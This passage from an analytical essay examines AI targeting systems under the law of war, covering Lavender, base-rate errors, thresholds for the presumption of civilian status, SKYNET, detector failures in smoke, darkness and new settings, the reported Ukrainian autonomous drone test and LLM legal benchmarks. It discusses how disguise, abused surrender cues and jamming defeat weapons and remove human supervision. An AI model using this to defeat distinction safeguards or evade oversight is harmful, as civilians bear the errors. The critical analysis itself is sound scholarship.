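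The army disputed this in a statement to The Guardian in April 2024, saying it did not use an AI system that identified terrorist operatives or tried to predict whether a person was one. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the conditions in international law and the army's own directives. A database can hold scores that another program produced, so part of the disagreement may be about words. The claim that no system tried to predict membership is harder to reconcile with a lecture that the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre gave in February 2023. He described finding unknown members of a group by starting from known ones, ranking other people by their characteristics and setting a threshold, though he also said people made the decisions.

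Human Rights Watch examined that lecture in September 2024, in *Questions and Answers: Israeli Military's Use of Digital Tools in Gaza*, and judged that the method was probably *positive-unlabelled learning*, in which developers have examples of only one category, here known militants, and treat everybody else as unknown. The technique suits the problem because no army has a verified list of people who are not militants. It also makes errors harder to measure, because a person with a high score and no other evidence against them may be an undiscovered militant or a civilian whose contacts happen to raise the score, and the training data cannot show which.

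In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli intelligence database that listed more than 47,000 people in Gaza as members of the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. As of May 2025 it recorded about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead, when Gaza's health ministry had reported about 53,000 deaths in total. The outlets concluded that roughly 83% of the dead were civilians, and the army said the figures were incorrect. Even if the figures were right, they would not give an error rate for Lavender, because many of the dead were bystanders in strikes on somebody else, the army had other ways of choosing targets, and the database entries are themselves labels that intelligence staff assigned.

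## Error rates, base rates and the rule for cases of doubt

Israeli intelligence staff reportedly found a 10% error rate for Lavender, measured as a share of the people the system had flagged. Developers often instead report the share of all civilians whom a system wrongly flags. That share can be small even when most of the people flagged are civilians, because it does not account for the number of fighters in the population.

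### How a 95% accurate system can be wrong five times out of six

A *false positive* is a protected person whom the system wrongly labels as a lawful target, and a *false negative* is a lawful target that it misses. The *base rate* is the share of lawful targets among the people the system observes.

Suppose a system observes 10,000 people in a district, of whom 100 are fighters and the rest civilians, so the base rate is 1%. It correctly classifies 95% of the fighters and 95% of the civilians.

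| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Civilians | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged people, or about 16%, are fighters. The share is this low because there are 99 civilians for every fighter, even though the system rarely misclassifies a civilian.

Bayes' rule gives the same result for any base rate. Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the share of fighters whom the system flags, and *f* the share of civilians whom it flags, called the false-positive rate. The flagged fighters then make up *sb* of the whole population and the flagged civilians *f*(1 − *b*), so the share of flagged people who are fighters is:

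*P*(fighter | flagged) = *sb* ÷ (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

In the example this is 0.0095 ÷ (0.0095 + 0.0495), or 0.16. The rule is often easier to use with odds. Being flagged multiplies the odds that someone is a fighter by *s* ÷ *f*, which here is 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, so odds of 1 to 99 become 19 to 99.

If half of the 10,000 people were fighters, the same system would flag 4,750 fighters and 250 civilians, and 95% of the flagged people would be fighters. An army could therefore test a system on equal numbers of fighters and civilians, get an excellent result, and then use it in a town where five out of six people it flags are civilians.

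For 95% of the people it flags in the district with 100 fighters to be fighters, the system could flag only five civilians along with 95 fighters. That is about one civilian in 2,000, a false-positive rate roughly a hundred times lower than before. A higher threshold would reduce false positives, but the system would then miss more fighters.

### Turning the presumption into a threshold

Before a machine can apply the presumption of civilian status, someone has to decide how much doubt is too much.

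One way to set the threshold for attacking is to compare the expected harm from the two kinds of error. Let *p* be the probability that a person is a fighter, *C* the harm of wrongly killing a civilian and *M* the harm of missing a fighter. Attacking has the lower expected harm when (1 − *p*)*C* is less than *pM*, that is, when *p* exceeds *C* ÷ (*C* + *M*). If wrongly killing a civilian counts 19 times as heavily as missing a fighter, the threshold is 19 ÷ 20, or 95%.

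| Weight of a civilian's death against a missed fighter | Required probability | Expected civilians among 100 people attacked exactly at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 |
| 4 | 80% | 20 |
| 19 | 95% | 5 |
| 99 | 99% | 1 |

Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, argues that armed forces using AI will have to set such a threshold. The paper gives 80% as an example and 50% as the minimum, because below 50% the person is more likely to be a civilian. Under the formula, a 50% threshold implies that killing a civilian is no worse than missing a fighter. That is hard to reconcile with the presumption of civilian status, because someone who is only 51% sure is still in doubt.

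The formula assumes that the weapon must either attack or lose the fighter. If it can keep watching without much harm, waiting may be better than both, and the threshold for attacking should be higher. The harm of letting a fighter go also varies, since one who is about to fire into a crowd is more dangerous than one asleep at home.

A threshold applies to each person, but the 95% in the earlier example is an average over everyone the system flags. If a system flags 50 people who are certainly fighters and 50 who each have a 90% chance of being one, the average is 95%, yet half the people fall below a 95% threshold.

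### Why lawyers avoid a number

Additional Protocol I does not state how certain an attacker must be, and Vestner finds no clearly established customary rule that does. The usual standard is what a reasonable commander would conclude in good faith from the information available.

Some governments have resisted anything stricter. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after commanders have assessed the information reasonably available to them, and that it does not override their duty to protect their troops. The US Defense Department went further. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* quotes an earlier edition of the department's Law of War Manual, which denied that customary law contained any such presumption. The department objected that the presumption might hold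 commanders to a level of certainty that is unrealistic in combat. Since a 2023 revision, the manual has required commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates that they are lawful targets, but it still doesn't express the required certainty as a percentage.

States have good reasons to avoid setting a fixed numerical threshold for certainty. A commander with an hour to check a target should be more certain than one with ten seconds. By publishing a threshold of 95%, a state would also be saying officially that up to one in twenty of the people it deliberately attacks may be civilians. And no probability can settle a legal disagreement, such as whether someone who assembles bombs in a workshop is taking a direct part in hostilities.

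However, a weapon that acts on scores has a threshold whether or not a lawyer has approved it. If lawyers decline to choose one, engineers will have to, and they may choose it without asking how many civilian deaths it would lead to. Vestner expects the thresholds chosen for machines to influence human decisions too. Allies that operate together might come to use the same thresholds, though some states may refuse to agree on any so that they keep their freedom of action.

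### Honest mistakes of fact

International lawyers disagree about whether an attacker who kills civilians through an honest and reasonable mistake has broken the principle of distinction. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, explores this with a hypothetical case in which an automated system defends a military base near a front line. The system looks for people who carry weapons, come within a set distance and show signs of hostile intent, such as avoiding roads or ignoring warnings. Fighters attack a nearby village, and the villagers flee through the fields towards the base after dark. They carry machetes for protection and do not respond to the base's lights and audio warnings.

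In one version of the story, the commander asks human sentries to check whether the group is hostile. They wrongly confirm that it is, and the commander orders the system to fire. Pacholska considers it defensible to say this does not violate the principle of distinction, as long as no other precaution was feasible. In the other version, the system fires without any separate confirmation. Pacholska concludes that this is a violation, because nobody did everything feasible to verify the target, and that the state is responsible because its commander chose to use the weapon.

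Lawyers who think even reasonable mistakes are violations point out that the basic treaty rule does not mention intent, while the separate crime of wilfully attacking civilians does. Their opponents reply that "directing" an attack at civilians implies some intent to attack them. Pacholska finds modest support for this reply in a 2005 award by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, a 2017 British court ruling, and the official positions of Israel, New Zealand and the United States. Criminal law is clearer, since under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court a mistake of fact excuses a defendant only if it negates the mental element that the crime requires. In 1948, a US military tribunal at Nuremberg likewise judged a German general by conditions as they appeared to him at the time.

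The story also shows that a base rate can change overnight. On most nights, nearly all the armed people who cross the fields and ignore warnings may be attackers. On the night the village flees, nearly all of them are civilians, although the software and its target profile have not changed.

The law on honest mistakes is difficult to apply to an autonomous weapon, because a military that knows the weapon's false-positive rate can estimate how many strikes will be wrong, even though it cannot tell which ones. The total number of mistaken deaths is then an expected result of using the weapon, even if each death may be a mistake. Tim McFarland and Jai Galliott, whom Pacholska quotes, hold that users who cannot foresee that a weapon will engage only legal targets cannot meet their obligations. Read literally, this would rule out any weapon with an error rate above zero. It is more workable to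 read it as requiring users to have good evidence that the rate is very low where they intend to use the weapon, and to add any feasible check that would lower it further.

### Scores that do not match probabilities

A threshold of 95% protects civilians only if the weapon's scores are *calibrated*, meaning that about 95% of the people who receive a score of 0.95 are fighters. The softmax formula does not guarantee this. If only 70% of the people with that score are fighters, 30 of every 100 the weapon attacks will be civilians, instead of the five its designers expected.

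Scores that are perfectly calibrated in testing can become badly wrong when the base rate changes. Suppose half the people in the test are fighters. A score of 0.95 then means the evidence is 19 times as likely to come from a fighter as from a civilian. In a district where 1% of people are fighters, the same evidence raises the odds from 1:99 to only 19:99. A person who scores 0.95 there has a 16% chance of being a fighter, and a weapon with its threshold at 0.95 would attack that person.

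The correction is simple if the local base rate is known. In this district, the designers would have to raise the threshold from 0.95 to about 0.9995. But armies rarely know how many fighters live in a district, and two armies that disagree about the legal status of bomb-makers would reach different counts. Training datasets are a poor guide to the local base rate. In Shatnawi's published dataset, for instance, 27% of the images labelled as soldiers or civilians show soldiers, which reflects what images were available.

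### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its weapon flags fewer than one civilian in 2,000, the rate needed in the example with 100 fighters. If the true rate were exactly one in 2,000, the probability of getting no false positives in *n* independent tests on civilians would be:

(1 − 1/2,000)^*n*

If the weapon makes no mistakes in about 6,000 tests, the result supports the claim at 95% confidence, meaning that a weapon with a worse error rate than claimed would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. In general, *n* tests without an error support a rate below roughly 3 ÷ *n*. One false positive raises the number of tests needed to about 9,500, and two raise it to about 12,600.

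Existing image collections are small by this standard. Shatnawi's has 2,644 images of "people", and even a system that made no errors on that many new images would support only the claim that its error rate is below about one in 880.

The 6,000 tests also have to represent the civilians the weapon will encounter. If only 60 of them involve farmers carrying rifles, the false-positive rate for those farmers could still be nearly 5% even if the weapon classifies all 60 correctly. To support the one-in-2,000 claim for armed farmers, the manufacturer would need about 6,000 tests on them alone. The same applies to wounded soldiers and people trying to surrender.

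The error rate also depends on what counts as one test. A weapon that circles over a village may assess the same person many times. If each assessment has a one-in-2,000 chance of a false positive and the errors are independent, a civilian assessed 100 times has nearly a 5% chance of being flagged at least once.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, so that an error in one does not make an error in another more likely. Tests of different copies of a weapon are not independent if the copies run the same software. If one copy mistakes a farm tool for a rifle, the others will probably make the same mistake when they see that tool. Testing ten copies on the same 600 scenes therefore provides about as much evidence as 600 tests, not 6,000.

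Testing on different scenes does not always make the tests independent. Suppose a military tries out 1,000 copies of the software for six days, with each copy assessing a different civilian each day, and finds no errors in the 6,000 tests. Suppose also that the software mistakes a certain harvesting tool for a rifle, and that farmers all carry the tool on one day in every hundred. On that day, all 1,000 copies flag the civilians they see. The long-run false-positive rate is one in 100, twenty times the claimed limit, but a six-day trial has a 94% chance of missing the harvest and finding nothing wrong. If errors at the same rate were independent, the trial would be expected to produce about 60.

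Shared errors can also concentrate the harm in time. Independent errors would kill civilians slowly and fairly steadily, which might give commanders time to notice and stop. A shared error could cause hundreds of weapons to attack civilians on the same day, before anyone understood why. But because the weapons run identical software, engineers who find such an error can correct it in every copy.

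### SKYNET: scoring 55 million phones

The best-documented real example of these problems is an attempt by the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to find al-Qaeda couriers from mobile phone records in Pakistan. NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a set of slides from June of that year, describes the attempt. The former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked the slides, and The Intercept (2015) published them.

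The analysts started with seven phones that they believed belonged to couriers. They measured 80 features of how people used and travelled with their phones, then trained programs to find other phones with similar patterns. To test a program, they trained it on six of the seven phones and checked how highly it scored the seventh, leaving out each phone in turn. For comparison they used 100,000 random phones from Pakistan, assuming that none belonged to a courier.

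The slides compare methods at a miss rate of 50%, meaning the program fails to find half of the known couriers. The NSA planned to scan about 55 million phones, so each method's false-alarm rate determines how many phones it would wrongly flag.

| Method | False-alarm rate | Expected false alarms among 55 million phones |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the average courier, using all features | 20% | 11 million |
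| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest with extra training data | 0.008% | 4,400 |

Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* gave the figure of about 99,000 and described the 55 million as phone users, in a country of more than 180 million people. But the slides count "selectors" (phone identifiers). One person may have several, and a family may share one, so the 99,000 false alarms are not 99,000 people. The figure is also out of date, since the improved program described in the slides would produce about 4,400 false alarms.

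Both totals are large compared with any likely number of couriers. If the data included 1,000 courier phones (an invented figure), the programs would find 500 of them, which would make up about 0.5% of the phones flagged at the higher false-alarm rate and 10% at the lower one. For half of the flagged phones to belong to couriers, even at the lower rate, Pakistan would have needed 8,800 courier phones.

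Both rates are uncertain. With seven known couriers, a miss rate of 50% means the program found three or four, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from roughly 10% to 90%. A false-alarm rate of 0.008% is only about eight phones out of 100,000, so the true rate could easily be half or double that. The extra training data came from phone numbers in intelligence reports that contained the word "courier". Analysts kept the numbers with "interesting" travel patterns, so the labels depended partly on the behaviour the program was supposed to learn from.

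Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told SC Magazine that random forests were a good algorithm but that the NSA's training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and its validation inadequate. The NSA knew of very few couriers, which supports his criticism. The scores did contain some information, since 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones in the full scan were already under NSA surveillance, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. The analysts took this as a sign that they were "on the right track" and called the results preliminary. But surveillance reflects the agency's earlier suspicions, so the overlap does not prove that even those 21 phones belonged to couriers.

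The highest-scoring phone that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. The slides label him a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied to The Intercept. A journalist who travels to meet militants may use a phone much as a courier does, so phone use appears to have failed here as a proxy for being a courier. However, Zaidan already had a terrorist watch-list number, and The Intercept infers that the government had suspected him before the program scored his phone. The NSA presented the result as correct. If its label was wrong, an evaluation based on that label would count a false positive as a correct identification.

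### Whether SKYNET selected people for drone strikes

None of the published documents connects a SKYNET score to a drone strike, although some reports treated the people wrongly flagged as possible strike victims. NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a second set of leaked slides, lists the courier models as one of many inputs, alongside travel routes, frequent changes of SIM card and visits to airports. It also shows a "human in the loop" who analyses the travel reports and sets priorities. According to Just Security, analysis like SKYNET's was much more likely to be one of several sources of intelligence than to select targets on its own.

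Zaidan sued the US government in 2017, claiming that SKYNET had put him on a list of people to be killed. The US District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed his claim the following year in *Zaidan v. Trump*, calling the link between SKYNET and the kill list "mere speculation". He had not alleged that the United States had attacked anyone on the SKYNET list. The court ruled only on his allegations, before any examination of secret evidence, so the dismissal does not show that there was no link. Former NSA director Michael Hayden had said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations, but that does not establish that SKYNET was involved. The NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used SKYNET's results.

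An analyst who reviewed every flagged phone would still have needed other evidence to correct the program's mistakes, because Zaidan's travel records would have looked like a courier's to the analyst too. Even perfect detection of couriers would not have settled who could be attacked. Just Security warns that relying on phone records could replace the test of direct participation with one based on whom a person knows.

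## Why battlefield conditions make both approaches less reliable

An error rate measured in testing applies only in conditions like those of the test. On a test range, engineers know who everybody is, can wait for a clear day and have a working radio link. In a war, smoke and darkness hide people, the enemy jams radios, some fighters try to pass for civilians, and places and clothes differ from those in the training data. The ICRC notes that hacking, deception and other interference are less of a problem in peacetime, and concludes that autonomous weapons are "inherently less reliable" in armed conflict.

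Rule-based systems and learned classifiers fail differently in these conditions. A rule-based system still applies its rules exactly as written, but its information about the scene may be false or missing. A classifier assigns a label to any input, and that label can be wrong even when the confidence score is high. A weapon with written rules would probably have both problems, because much of its information would come from a classifier.

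### Smoke, darkness and partial views

In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) measured how well drone software finds people in bad conditions. They took two public collections of search-and-rescue images, one showing wilderness from high altitude and the other showing actors playing lost or injured people, and added simulated smoke, dust, rain and other effects. They trained three detectors of different designs on the clear images and fixed each detector's confidence threshold before the test, since nobody can readjust it for every change of weather during a mission. The table gives the share of people found under the most severe version of each effect, with ranges covering all three detectors and both collections.

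| Condition | People found |
|---|---|
| Clear images | 75–89% |
| Glare on water | 61–68% |
| Smoke | 15–41% |
| Dust | 5–16% |
| Rain | 0.3–86% |
| Motion blur | 0–48% |
| Low light | 0% |

The low-light setting kept about 4.5% of the light, which corresponds to dim dusk, not night. The ranges for rain and blur are wide probably because the simulation scaled these effects to the image size, making them much larger relative to the people in the high-altitude pictures. The team simulated all the effects and applied them one at a time, whereas a real battlefield may combine several.

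Real night images gave a similar result. One of the detectors found two of the 759 people in 300 drone images taken at dusk or at night. The images showed city scenes, which were unfamiliar to the detector, and this may explain part of the failure. Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not run the detector on daytime images of the same places, which would have separated the effect of darkness from that of the setting.

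For a rescue team, missing a person is the worst error. A weapon that misses a fighter merely fails to attack, but the same weakness makes it miss civilians near a target. Its detector then gives the same output as it would for an empty field. In a system like Arkin's governor, a family hidden by dust beside an enemy truck would add nothing to the estimate of collateral damage, and the attack could pass the check. Missing the family would make the weapon more likely to fire, even though its rules were working correctly.

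Glare also caused one detector to detect people where there were none. Its false alarms on the lower-altitude images rose from 33 to 655. A human operator might dismiss many of these at a glance, but an autonomous weapon has no operator to do so.

When an object is partly hidden, a classifier may give it the wrong label instead of missing it. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested models that match pictures to written descriptions. One model identified 81% of pictures correctly when choosing among 18 types of military vehicle. Its accuracy fell by 22 percentage points when wide bars covered about 80% of the picture, and by 60 points when fine, rain-like streaks covered the same amount. How much of an object is visible is therefore a poor guide to whether the model can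 still recognise it.

A person's legal status can depend on something hidden from view. For example, rubble may hide a soldier's wounded legs but leave a helmet and rifle visible. A classifier might correctly label this person "soldier" with high confidence, even though the law forbids the attack.

### Places, seasons and equipment that differ from the training data

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can cause errors when a classifier relies on patterns that hold only in its training images. If most of the soldiers in those images wear summer uniforms in green fields, the classifier may come to depend on the fields to identify soldiers. In winter the fields are white, heavy coats cover the insignia, and civilians may be wearing army surplus.

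A classifier's accuracy can vary widely even within one war. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) applied a general-purpose classifier to 289 pictures of vehicles cut from three public videos from Ukraine. It classified 81% correctly in the first video, 45% in the second and 88% in the third. They link the difference to video quality. An army that tested the classifier only on the first and third videos would have expected more than 80% accuracy.

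*RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the shift. The researchers trained a detector on three collections of infrared drone images. Its mean average precision was 63.3 on new images from those collections, 50.8 on an unfamiliar collection with a similar viewpoint, and 25.6 on another filmed from much lower altitude. When they added real infrared images from the two unfamiliar collections to the training data, the scores on those collections rose to 67.5 and 52.3. The low-altitude collection was still harder, but unfamiliarity alone had lowered the detector's score by about 27 points on that collection and 17 on the one with a similar viewpoint.

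Publicly available detectors also did badly on new footage from military sites in France and Norway. In the *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, none reached an average precision of 10% on small objects seen from the air. This measure requires the detector's box to fit the object closely, so a model could score lower for leaving out a tank's barrel. The models therefore missed objects altogether less often than the figure suggests. They did much better on people who filled a large part of the picture.

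These measurements cover vehicles, or people in a single category, so they are only indirect evidence about telling combatants from civilians. That task is probably at least as sensitive to a change of place, because what farmers wear and carry differs between neighbouring provinces, while a tank has the same shape in every country.

Distribution shift affects written rules too, even though they are not trained on data. Suppose a rule treats any group of five or more trucks driving at night as a military convoy. It may be accurate for months on a front where only armies travel that way, then misidentify a convoy of villagers evacuating at night. Rules do have the advantage that an officer can read them, compare them with the local situation and withdraw them. Alblas and colleagues add that, in testing, engineers can analyse how a rule-based system might fail because its behaviour is explicit,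 but they cannot check every image that a classifier might receive.

### Jamming and the loss of supervision

Jamming drowns out radio signals with interference, which can cut a weapon off from its human supervisor and from any intelligence that person could pass on. According to the ICRC, nearly all autonomous weapons in use today have a supervisor who can intervene, so their record so far depends partly on a safeguard that jamming can remove. An attacker who learns that a target is protected cannot cancel the attack if the weapon no longer receives orders.

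A rule-based weapon that cannot receive updates works with old information. Suppose headquarters learns, ten minutes after launch, that the trucks in the area are carrying refugees. Nobody can add this to the weapon's evidence blackboard, so the statement that would block the attack is missing. Interference with navigation signals can also put false statements on the blackboard. A weapon that has miscalculated its own position may treat a target as inside the kill zone when the target is in the next village.

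A classifier that runs on the weapon's own computer is equally accurate with or without a communications link, which is part of its appeal to armies that face heavy jamming. But jamming cuts off the person who might have looked at the image and seen that the classifier had labeled a farmer with a hoe as a soldier. Without that check, a high score for the wrong label leads directly to a strike.

Designers can program the weapon to break off its attack when the link fails. It then won't kill anyone unsupervised, but an enemy with a jammer can stop it at any time. If it is designed to continue instead, its safety depends entirely on what people loaded into it before launch.

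### The 2024 drone test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 New Scientist reported that Ukrainian forces had tested drones that attacked people without human supervision. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test around mid-2024, near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* (2026), the ten quadcopters were to fly three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switch to what their maker called "Terminator mode", in which onboard software searched for targets in a set area.

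The drones sent back no video and received no commands. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist, "Everything it sees will be killed" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, 2026). People later flew piloted drones over the area and found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck, according to Niles's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

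The claim rests on the word of Kokhanovskyy, a co-owner of a drone company, who spoke two years after the test at a press event that the Ukrainian embassy hosted. Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test, and its military did not answer New Scientist's questions. As a drone maker, he has a commercial reason to describe his products as deadly, but he was describing something that his government officially does not do, which makes it less likely that he was simply advertising.

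Even if every detail is correct, nobody could calculate an error rate from this test without knowing how many people the drones detected, which ones they attacked, and each person's legal status at that moment. The later flight recorded only what was left on the ground. Uniforms on the two bodies would show that they were soldiers, but not whether either had been lying wounded or had raised his hands. The count would leave out a civilian who was hit and crawled away, as well as anyone a drone attacked and missed.

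The sample is also far too small. Even if the drones made exactly three strikes, on the two soldiers and the truck, and all three were lawful, the result would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a weapon that gets up to 63% of its strikes wrong.

When a drone's mission is jammed, it is hard to verify what the drone saw or targeted, even afterwards. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, calls this impossible, which is slightly too strong because a drone can store its own images, and Ukrainian investigators recovered data from Russian drones after the Zaporizhzhia strike. But an exploding drone may destroy its recording, and the wreckage usually lies where only the enemy can collect it. Small Wars Journal adds that missing operator logs and video make violations easier to deny.

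The location makes the test even weaker as evidence about distinction. *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, a newsletter article by Craig S. Smith, contrasts an empty stretch of front line, where a commander can more easily assume that everyone is hostile, with a city. If only soldiers remained near Chasiv Yar, software that could only detect people would have been right about the status of almost everyone who was not hors de combat. Whoever chose the area would have made the distinction, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the software could.

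Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that existing restrictions had kept the project from going further. An academic the magazine consulted instead concluded that the attack must have shown that keeping humans in control is militarily more effective. Without published results, the test supports neither explanation.

### Disguise and adaptation

Unlike smoke and darkness, people can respond to a weapon, for example by disguising its targets. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. Its mean average precision was 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on 303 pictures of camouflaged ones.

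The pictures were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, so the vehicles were still easy to see, but similar types were hard to tell apart. Confusing one enemy tank with another does not violate the principle of distinction. However, the result suggests how much the detector depended on surface details that a crew can alter, and people can alter their own appearance more easily than a crew can alter a vehicle's.

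If a fighter wears civilian clothes, a cautious rule-based weapon detects no uniform and holds its fire. A classifier trained on uniforms may well label the fighter a civilian with high confidence. Both errors spare a lawful target, but the army's response could endanger civilians. If it keeps losing soldiers to fighters the weapon ignores, it will be tempted to broaden the target profile to include features that civilians share.

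A cue can also become less reliable while the profile stays the same. In a district with 100 fighters and 900 civilians, 80 of the fighters and 18 of the civilians might carry a certain kind of bag. A weapon that attacks people with this bag would target fighters 82% of the time, which is already too low for most readings of the presumption of civilian status. Once fighters learn that the bag draws fire, most of them will stop carrying it. If only ten still carry it and the civilians change nothing, just 36% of the people who match the profile will be fighters, but the weapon would still get its old score on the old test images.

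Civilians could also protect themselves by giving up the bag, if they knew it was part of a target profile and could do without it. But armies keep target profiles secret so that fighters cannot adapt to them, and this also prevents civilians from learning what to avoid. Fighters are likely to find out sooner, because their organisation studies how its members die.

Fighters have the opposite incentive with cues that prevent an attack. If a weapon always spares people who raise their hands or wear a medical emblem, fighters gain by imitating them. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I forbids perfidy, which includes faking surrender, medical status, civilian status or wounds in order to kill, injure or capture an enemy.

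The prohibition does not keep cues stable, because some people break it and much deception is lawful. The law permits camouflage and decoys as ruses of war. A soldier who puts on civilian clothes only to get past a drone, and attacks nobody, may not have committed perfidy under Article 37, although soldiers have a separate duty to distinguish themselves from civilians when they attack or prepare to attack. A weapon that relies on clothing to tell soldiers from civilians can fail whether or not the disguise counts as perfidy.

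Human soldiers face the same tricks and may also stop trusting a signal after an enemy has abused it. But copies of a weapon share their software, so a deception that works once may work against all of them until engineers change the software. If the engineers remove the signal from the list of reasons to hold fire, every copy also stops sparing the people who use it sincerely.

### Better sensors, abstention and retraining

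Thermal cameras detect heat and do not need daylight, and Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend them for searches at night. These cameras would probably help a weapon notice civilians in the dark. However, thermal images do not show colour, so although they may reveal more people, they may give less information about who those people are. Distribution shift also affects thermal imaging, since the detector that Eker and colleagues tested was infrared.

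*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) reports that detectors built to find small drones in the sky missed more than half of their targets at the chosen threshold, even on footage from the collections they had trained on. They also consistently labelled aircraft as drones. The miss rate does not carry over to people on the ground, who are a different kind of target, but the confusion with aircraft shows that a classifier can still assign the wrong label when its sensor works in the dark.

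Combining sensors helps most when they fail for different reasons. If a camera and a thermal sensor each misclassify 5% of civilians as armed fighters, and the errors are independent, both will misclassify only 0.25%. But if both respond to the same long, thin object in a farmer's hands, the figure stays close to 5%. Requiring every sensor to identify a person as a combatant before an attack reduces false positives, but a sign of surrender or injury from any one sensor should be enough to hold fire.

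*Abstention* means that the weapon does not attack when its inputs look unreliable. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that this is easy to do for darkness, because an aircraft can measure the light around it. Rule-based systems could also abstain. Arkin's governor works with statements that are true or false, but designers could add a third value, "unknown", and block any attack that might be prohibited. Missing inputs would then prevent strikes instead of permitting them. However, "nobody here is wounded" would be unknown in most real scenes, so the weapon might hardly ever fire.

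Abstention works less well when the weapon misjudges an image that looks normal. Engineers can train a separate program to recognise unfamiliar images, and it might catch a vehicle or a landscape absent from the training data. But a farmer in an old army jacket or an unconscious soldier propped against a wall looks much like the soldiers in the training images, so neither is unusual enough to make the weapon abstain.

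The remaining option is to retrain the classifier with images of the new conditions. Stein and colleagues used generative AI to add artificial camouflage to some of their training pictures. This raised the score on vehicles with real camouflage from 56.8 to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the loss without any real pictures of camouflaged vehicles in the detector's training data. Eker and colleagues converted ordinary colour images from their two unfamiliar collections into artificial infrared ones. In the best versions, adding these alone to the training data raised the scores from 50.8 to 60.1 and from 25.6 to 40.6, a little over half of the gain from real infrared images.

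Other attempts were less successful. Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained their detectors on darkened images, which raised the share of people found in the most severe simulated darkness from zero to between 6% and 19%. On the real night images, the retrained detector found four of the 759 people, up from two. Retraining also made one of the three detectors noticeably worse in 17 of 24 other conditions.

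Van Woerden and colleagues retrained the last stage of one model on military vehicles, which raised its accuracy on clear images from 56% to 88%. They report that the model became less robust to simulated snow, but they measure robustness relative to accuracy on clear images. Multiplying their robustness score by that accuracy gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30% before retraining and 32% after, so almost none of the improvement on clear images carried over to snow.

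Ukraine has more suitable data than these researchers did. Smith describes a defence ministry collection with more than two million hours of drone footage and millions of labelled military objects. Frequent retraining on such footage could do much to help models handle new seasons, places and vehicles. It is less promising for telling fighters from civilians, because somebody still has to establish the status of the people in the footage, and because fighters can change their habits again after each update. Each new version would also need to be tested. A drone that flies without a communications link sends back no footage, so the army would need another way to find out which people the drone had attacked by mistake.

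## Language models that reason about the law of war

A language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude can read a description of a situation alongside a treaty and write a legal conclusion, and many can also read images. They reopen the question of whether the distinction can be codified, because nobody has to predict which facts will matter or write a rule for each case. If someone runs towards a checkpoint, a model could take into account that a school has just closed. In the case of the thief at the fence, it could use a report about where earlier stolen weapons ended up, which is information that no picture contains.

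A language model given the relevant facts in words is not limited to a list of conditions that sensors can detect, so it seems to supply the judgement that rules and image classifiers lack. But a weapon would also have to perceive the scene correctly and act on the legal conclusion, and success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others.

### Legal questions with agreed answers

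*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions, each with three possible answers. The questions came from American military texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and professional ethics. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 did best, averaging 95.4% across the categories, while the much smaller Mistral 7B averaged 81.1%. Even the stronger models did less well on the treatment of detainees and on moral reasoning.

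In one question, destroying a target would probably kill 15 civilians, and the model must identify what limits the attack. The correct answer restates the rule of proportionality. The wrong answers are that any civilian death makes an attack illegal and that civilians killed incidentally have no protection. A model can answer correctly by recalling the rule, without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive, which a commander would need to know.

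The questions also leave out most of the disputed law. Several people independently checked a subset, and the team removed the items on which they disagreed. A test with an answer key needs questions with agreed answers, but this excludes cases like the bomb-maker in a workshop or the civilian who launches an autonomous hacking system, where experts have not agreed on an answer. The high scores are good evidence that models know the settled rules.

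### The Red Lines simulations

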